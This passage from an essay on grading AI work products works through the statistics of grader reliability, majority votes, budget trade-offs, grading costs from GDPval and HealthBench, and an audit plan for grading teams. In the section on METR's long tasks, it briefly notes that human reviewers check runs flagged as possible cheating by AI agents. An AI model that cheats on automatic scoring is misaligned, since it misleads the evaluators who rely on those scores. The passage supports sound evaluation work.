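Graders may also share errors about particular products without being biased overall, for example if they all trained at the same firm. If any two graders' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of six graders is only as accurate as that of three independent ones, and the average of a hundred is less accurate than that of five. Shared errors also make graders agree more, which raises the measured r. The formula then gives a smaller number of graders, even though their average is less trustworthy.

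Kishore built an error of this kind into the simulation by having the AI graders, unlike the human raters, give extra credit for length. The AI graders' combined score still had a reliability of 0.93, partly because the reliability calculation counted some of their shared error as real differences between responses. The score also agreed with the human raters at least as well as the humans agreed with each other. The error appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between AI and human scores with the length of each response.

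A majority vote can be less accurate than a single grader. If 60% of experts would prefer the wrong product because they overlook the same flaw, one grader is wrong 60% of the time and a majority of 25 is wrong about 85% of the time.

How graders' verdicts are combined matters most for serious faults that are easy to miss. Experts called about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries in GDPval catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If each grader independently has a 40% chance of noticing such a fault, a majority of three would flag it 35% of the time and a majority of five only 32%, but at least one of three would notice it 78% of the time. A team looking for dangerous mistakes should therefore investigate any specific objection, even if the other graders disagree. Some objections will be false alarms, but checking one named figure takes much less time than regrading the whole report.

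### Majority votes when experts agree 71% of the time

Experts comparing long work products agreed about 71% of the time. How much a vote among several experts improves on one expert's judgment depends on why they agreed at that rate.

Suppose every comparison is equally hard, and each grader sides with the consensus (the product most experts would prefer) with probability p. Two graders agree if both side with the consensus or both go against it:

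p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

This gives p = 0.82. The majority of three graders matches the consensus when at least two of them do, which happens 92% of the time. The majority matches it 96% of the time with five graders and 98% with seven.

The same 71% agreement would arise if experts were evenly divided on 58% of the pairs and unanimous on the other 42%. Two graders would then agree on all the unanimous pairs and half the divided ones (0.42 + 0.29 = 0.71). An odd number of graders always produces a majority on a divided pair, but a new panel would reverse it half the time. Two panels of five would therefore still agree on only 71% of pairs, compared with 92% if every pair were equally hard.

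The table shows how often the votes would split in each way.

| Graders and split | Every pair equally hard | 58% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders, 2–0 | 71% | 71% |
| Three graders, 3–0 | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Four graders, 4–0 | 46% | 49% |
| Four graders, 3–1 | 41% | 29% |
| Four graders, 2–2 | 13% | 22% |
| Five graders, 5–0 | 38% | 46% |
| Five graders, 4–1 | 41% | 18% |
| Five graders, 3–2 | 21% | 36% |

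Two or three graders per pair aren't enough to tell these situations apart, however many pairs they judge. Three graders who aren't unanimous always split 2–1, so the agreement rate determines how often they are unanimous. Four graders can split either 3–1 or 2–2, and coin flips produce more 2–2 splits. With five graders, the difference is large enough that 50 pairs would identify the right situation about 97% of the time. Four graders would need 100 pairs to do almost as well, which takes 400 verdicts instead of 250.

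Real comparisons probably fall between these extremes, with some clear, some evenly split, and many that most experts would decide the same way. When a pair divides experts 60 to 40, it takes about 40 graders to identify the majority view with 90% confidence. Calling such a pair a tie takes fewer graders and is more informative.

A team that decides by majority vote of three graders doesn't have to pay for three verdicts every time. If the first two graders agree, the third can't change the result, so the team needs a third only for the 29% of pairs on which the first two disagree. This averages 2.3 verdicts per pair and gives the same decisions. A panel of five that stops as soon as three graders agree averages about 3.6 verdicts per pair.

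### One output or an average over many

A company deciding whether to send a particular report to a client needs several graders to get a dependable verdict on that report. A developer comparing two models usually needs only each model's average over many outputs. Errors in grading single outputs partly cancel in that average, and the developer can often learn more by grading new outputs than by regrading the same ones.

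If a team grades N outputs with k different graders each, and single scores have a variance of 1, the error variance of the average is

r/N + (1 − r)/(Nk)

The first term arises because the outputs are only a sample of what the model might produce, so adding graders doesn't reduce it. If r is 0.46, as it was for judges choosing prison terms in the 1979 survey, grading 100 outputs three times each gives an error variance of 0.0046 + 0.0018 = 0.0064. Grading 300 outputs once each requires the same 300 verdicts but gives an error variance of 0.0033, about half as much.

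Several studies of real ratings support spreading a fixed budget over more items instead of collecting more ratings on each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) simulated evaluations with a fixed budget and found that rating a full set of documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) paid online workers to help test explanations of what individual neurons in an AI model respond to, and found that one or two raters per input gave the lowest error for most budgets. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of conversations that people had labelled for emotion, and found that a second extra label on the same item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first. Spreading labels across more items beat concentrating them on fewer in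 all 15 budget comparisons, though the paper warns that this isn't a universal rule.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found instead that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison between two models more reproducible. One likely reason is that some measures need an accurate human score for every item. Suppose model A's predicted scores miss the typical expert's by 2 points, model B's miss by 4, and a single expert's noise is 20 points. If each item is scored by one expert, both models appear to miss by about 16 points, and the difference between them is only a quarter of a point. If each item's score is the average of 100 experts, the difference is 1.7 points. Using a hundredth as many items makes the comparison ten times less precise, but in this example the gain from less noisy scores is larger.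 A team that uses human grades as an answer key for testing an automated grader may therefore need many graders per output, while one that only wants an average score does not.

Grading more outputs helps less if the same few people grade them, because level noise shrinks only with the number of graders. In the 1979 survey, level noise made up about 35% of the noise variance. At that level, dividing 300 outputs among three graders would give an error variance of 0.066, about 20 times the figure for 300 separate graders. With 30 graders it would still be 0.009. HealthBench's physicians differed much less in severity, so 30 of them would bring the error variance within about a fifth of the figure for 300 separate graders.

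*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows that an evaluation needs a larger budget to produce a statistically significant result when researchers account for the same raters appearing on many items. It also needs more raters. For one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on a set of chatbot safety ratings. On a set of toxicity ratings, it rose from 9 to 20 under a slightly different method.

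Few teams can recruit hundreds of specialists. A team comparing two models can avoid most of the problem by giving each grader the same number of outputs from each model, so that a harsh grader lowers both averages by the same amount.

### Grading costs

New outputs take little time to produce if the tasks already exist, but each GDPval task also needed a professional's own work for comparison. That work took 404 minutes on average, while an expert's first verdict took 109. For a fixed amount of expert time, the number of graders per output that minimises the error variance is √((1 − r)/r × (time per new task / time per verdict)). With r = 0.42, this gives √(1.38 × 3.7) = 2.3, so a team testing one model should use about two graders per task. If seven models are tested on the same tasks, the time per new task is divided among them and the best number falls to about one. Both figures are slightly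 low because they leave out the time spent writing and reviewing the tasks.

At just over an hour each, GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year for one expert. At 109 minutes each, they would take 3,600 hours and cost $170,000 per model at median wages, though experts this experienced probably charge more. The true time is probably between the two, since experts work faster when they already know the task.

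Using one grader for each attempt at a task instead of three would have cut these costs by two thirds. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, with r = 0.42, the standard error of the win rate would have risen by between 13% and 28%, depending on how much the quality of a model's work varies between attempts at the same task. At most, the error would have risen from about 2.3 percentage points to 2.6, or from 1.5 to 1.9. That seems worthwhile, but one grader per attempt gives no information about how much graders disagree. Adding a second grader on a random tenth of the attempts would provide a rough check on that disagreement.

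Four graders at 109 minutes each spend 436 minutes grading a single piece of work, which is longer than the 404 minutes a professional would need to produce it. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that having an expert review GPT-5's work, and redo it if it wasn't good enough, would be 1.12 times as fast as having the expert do every task. Adding a second reviewer would eliminate that saving. If a model's work were acceptable 80% of the time, two reviewers would still save time but three would not. A panel of six makes sense when the work is unusually important, or when the verdict will guide decisions about many other outputs.

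### What happens as tasks get longer

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

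METR can test such long tasks because software does most of the scoring. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, and people review only those flagged as possible cheating. If experts graded every run at 109 minutes each, they would need about 1,800 hours. But automatic scoring can't simply replace experts, because METR has found that AI agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole.

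If grading always took about 27% of the working time, as in GDPval, a verdict on a 27-hour task would take more than seven hours, and six graders would need 44. At the current rate of progress, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a year later six graders would need more than 400 hours for one piece of work. Nobody knows whether grading time grows in proportion. Experts may learn to check long work selectively, but a grader who took only 109 minutes over a 27-hour project would have one minute for every 15 minutes of work. Different graders would probably examine different parts, which would lower reliability. If a single grader's reliability fell from 0.42 to 0.30, reaching a combined reliability of 0.8 would take ten graders instead of six, which would use up some of the time saved per verdict.

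METR's November tests included some work that only people could score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Noise in the grading is one reason to expect this, since a change of one or two steps on a verbal scale could come from a different grader rather than a better model.

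Leaving checkable details, such as totals, to software can limit the cost. Experts could also divide a long report's sections among themselves, as long as someone still reads the whole, because sections that are sound on their own can contradict each other.

### A small audit for a grading team

A team that doesn't know its graders' reliability can't use the formula, and figures from other people's graders are only a starting point. The following plan assumes experts compare two work products and choose one. It needs ten graders and 300 verdicts.

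1. Draw 50 pairs at random from the team's ordinary work. Choosing difficult pairs would make the graders look less reliable than they are.
2. Assign five graders to each pair, so that each grader judges 25 pairs and any two graders have about 11 in common. Remove the models' names and vary the order of the pairs and of the two products.
3. Have each grader record separate judgments of accuracy, completeness and presentation, then an overall choice with a short reason.
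4. At least several weeks later, slip five of each grader's earlier pairs into a new batch, with new file names and the two products in the opposite order.
5. Add a few products with known, serious errors, and count how many graders notice each one.

At 109 minutes per verdict, the 250 first verdicts and 50 repeats would take 545 hours and cost about $26,000 at GDPval's rates. The planted errors would add to both. That is a lot for a small project but little compared with the thousands of hours a large evaluation takes.

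The results would be rough. If the graders agreed 71% of the time, the margin of error would be about seven points either way. That puts r between about 0.28 and 0.56, so the team would need between 4 and 11 graders to reach 0.8. Having two graders judge 125 pairs would cost the same, but the estimate would be no better and couldn't reveal coin flips. Halving the margin would take about 200 pairs.

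The hidden repeats show how much of the disagreement is occasion noise. If graders reversed 20% of their own choices and disagreed with one another on 29% of pairs, occasion noise would account for about 20/29, or 69%, of the noise variance. With fifty repeats, the margin of error on the 20% is about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a large problem from a small one. A low reversal rate is less informative than a high one because graders may repeat their first choice from memory, and a distinctive 30-page report is easier to remember than a pathology slide. The pathologists who reread skin lesions waited at least eight months, longer than most AI developers can wait.

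Graders should submit their verdicts before any discussion, and the team should keep the original entries. Discussion afterwards can correct an oversight, as it did for the breast pathology panel. But it doesn't reliably produce agreement, as Brooklyn's sentencing council shows, and agreement reached in a meeting is weak evidence of what the next grader will think. A sensible compromise is to let graders see each other's reasons after voting and then vote again privately, with the team recording both votes. Changes based on a specific fact, such as a wrong total, are more convincing than changes towards the most senior person's opinion.

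The separate judgments in step 3 help the team decide what to do about the disagreement. If graders agree about accuracy and presentation but choose different winners, they are weighing the two differently. Adding graders would show how common each view is, but the team would need clearer criteria to settle which one counts. If graders disagree about whether the same figure is correct, at least one of them is wrong, and more time, better reference material or another grader should help. If occasion noise is large, averaging will reduce it, and shorter grading sessions may help too.

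Clearer criteria can greatly reduce the grading needed. If they raised reliability from 0.42 to 0.58, reaching 0.8 would take three graders instead of six and save about five and a half hours per output. If an expert spent two days on the criteria for one task, the grading time saved would make up for it after three outputs. The gains are likely to be largest where graders now disagree most, as with the oncologists' outlines of lymph nodes.

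Rewriting only the worst criteria may not achieve much, since the choice of criterion explained little of the disagreement between HealthBench's physicians. In Borgohain and Mariathas's simplest model, that share was 3.9%, which implies that a typical criterion's rate of splits was about eight points above or below the average of 23%. If better wording brought every worse-than-average criterion down to the average, the overall rate would fall to about 19%. This is worth doing if the criteria will be used thousands of times.

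Clarifying the request given to the AI can remove part of what the test measures, as filling in the facts missing from HealthBench's conversations would. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find data. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts because it struggled to work out the context, a skill that a team may want to test.

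With 50 pairs and five graders per pair, a retest of new criteria on the same outputs could reliably detect only a large improvement, such as a fall in disagreement from 29% to about 16%. The team should also repeat the planted errors. If graders agree more but notice fewer of these errors, they are focusing on the wrong things because of the new criteria, and the team should rewrite the criteria before hiring anyone else.
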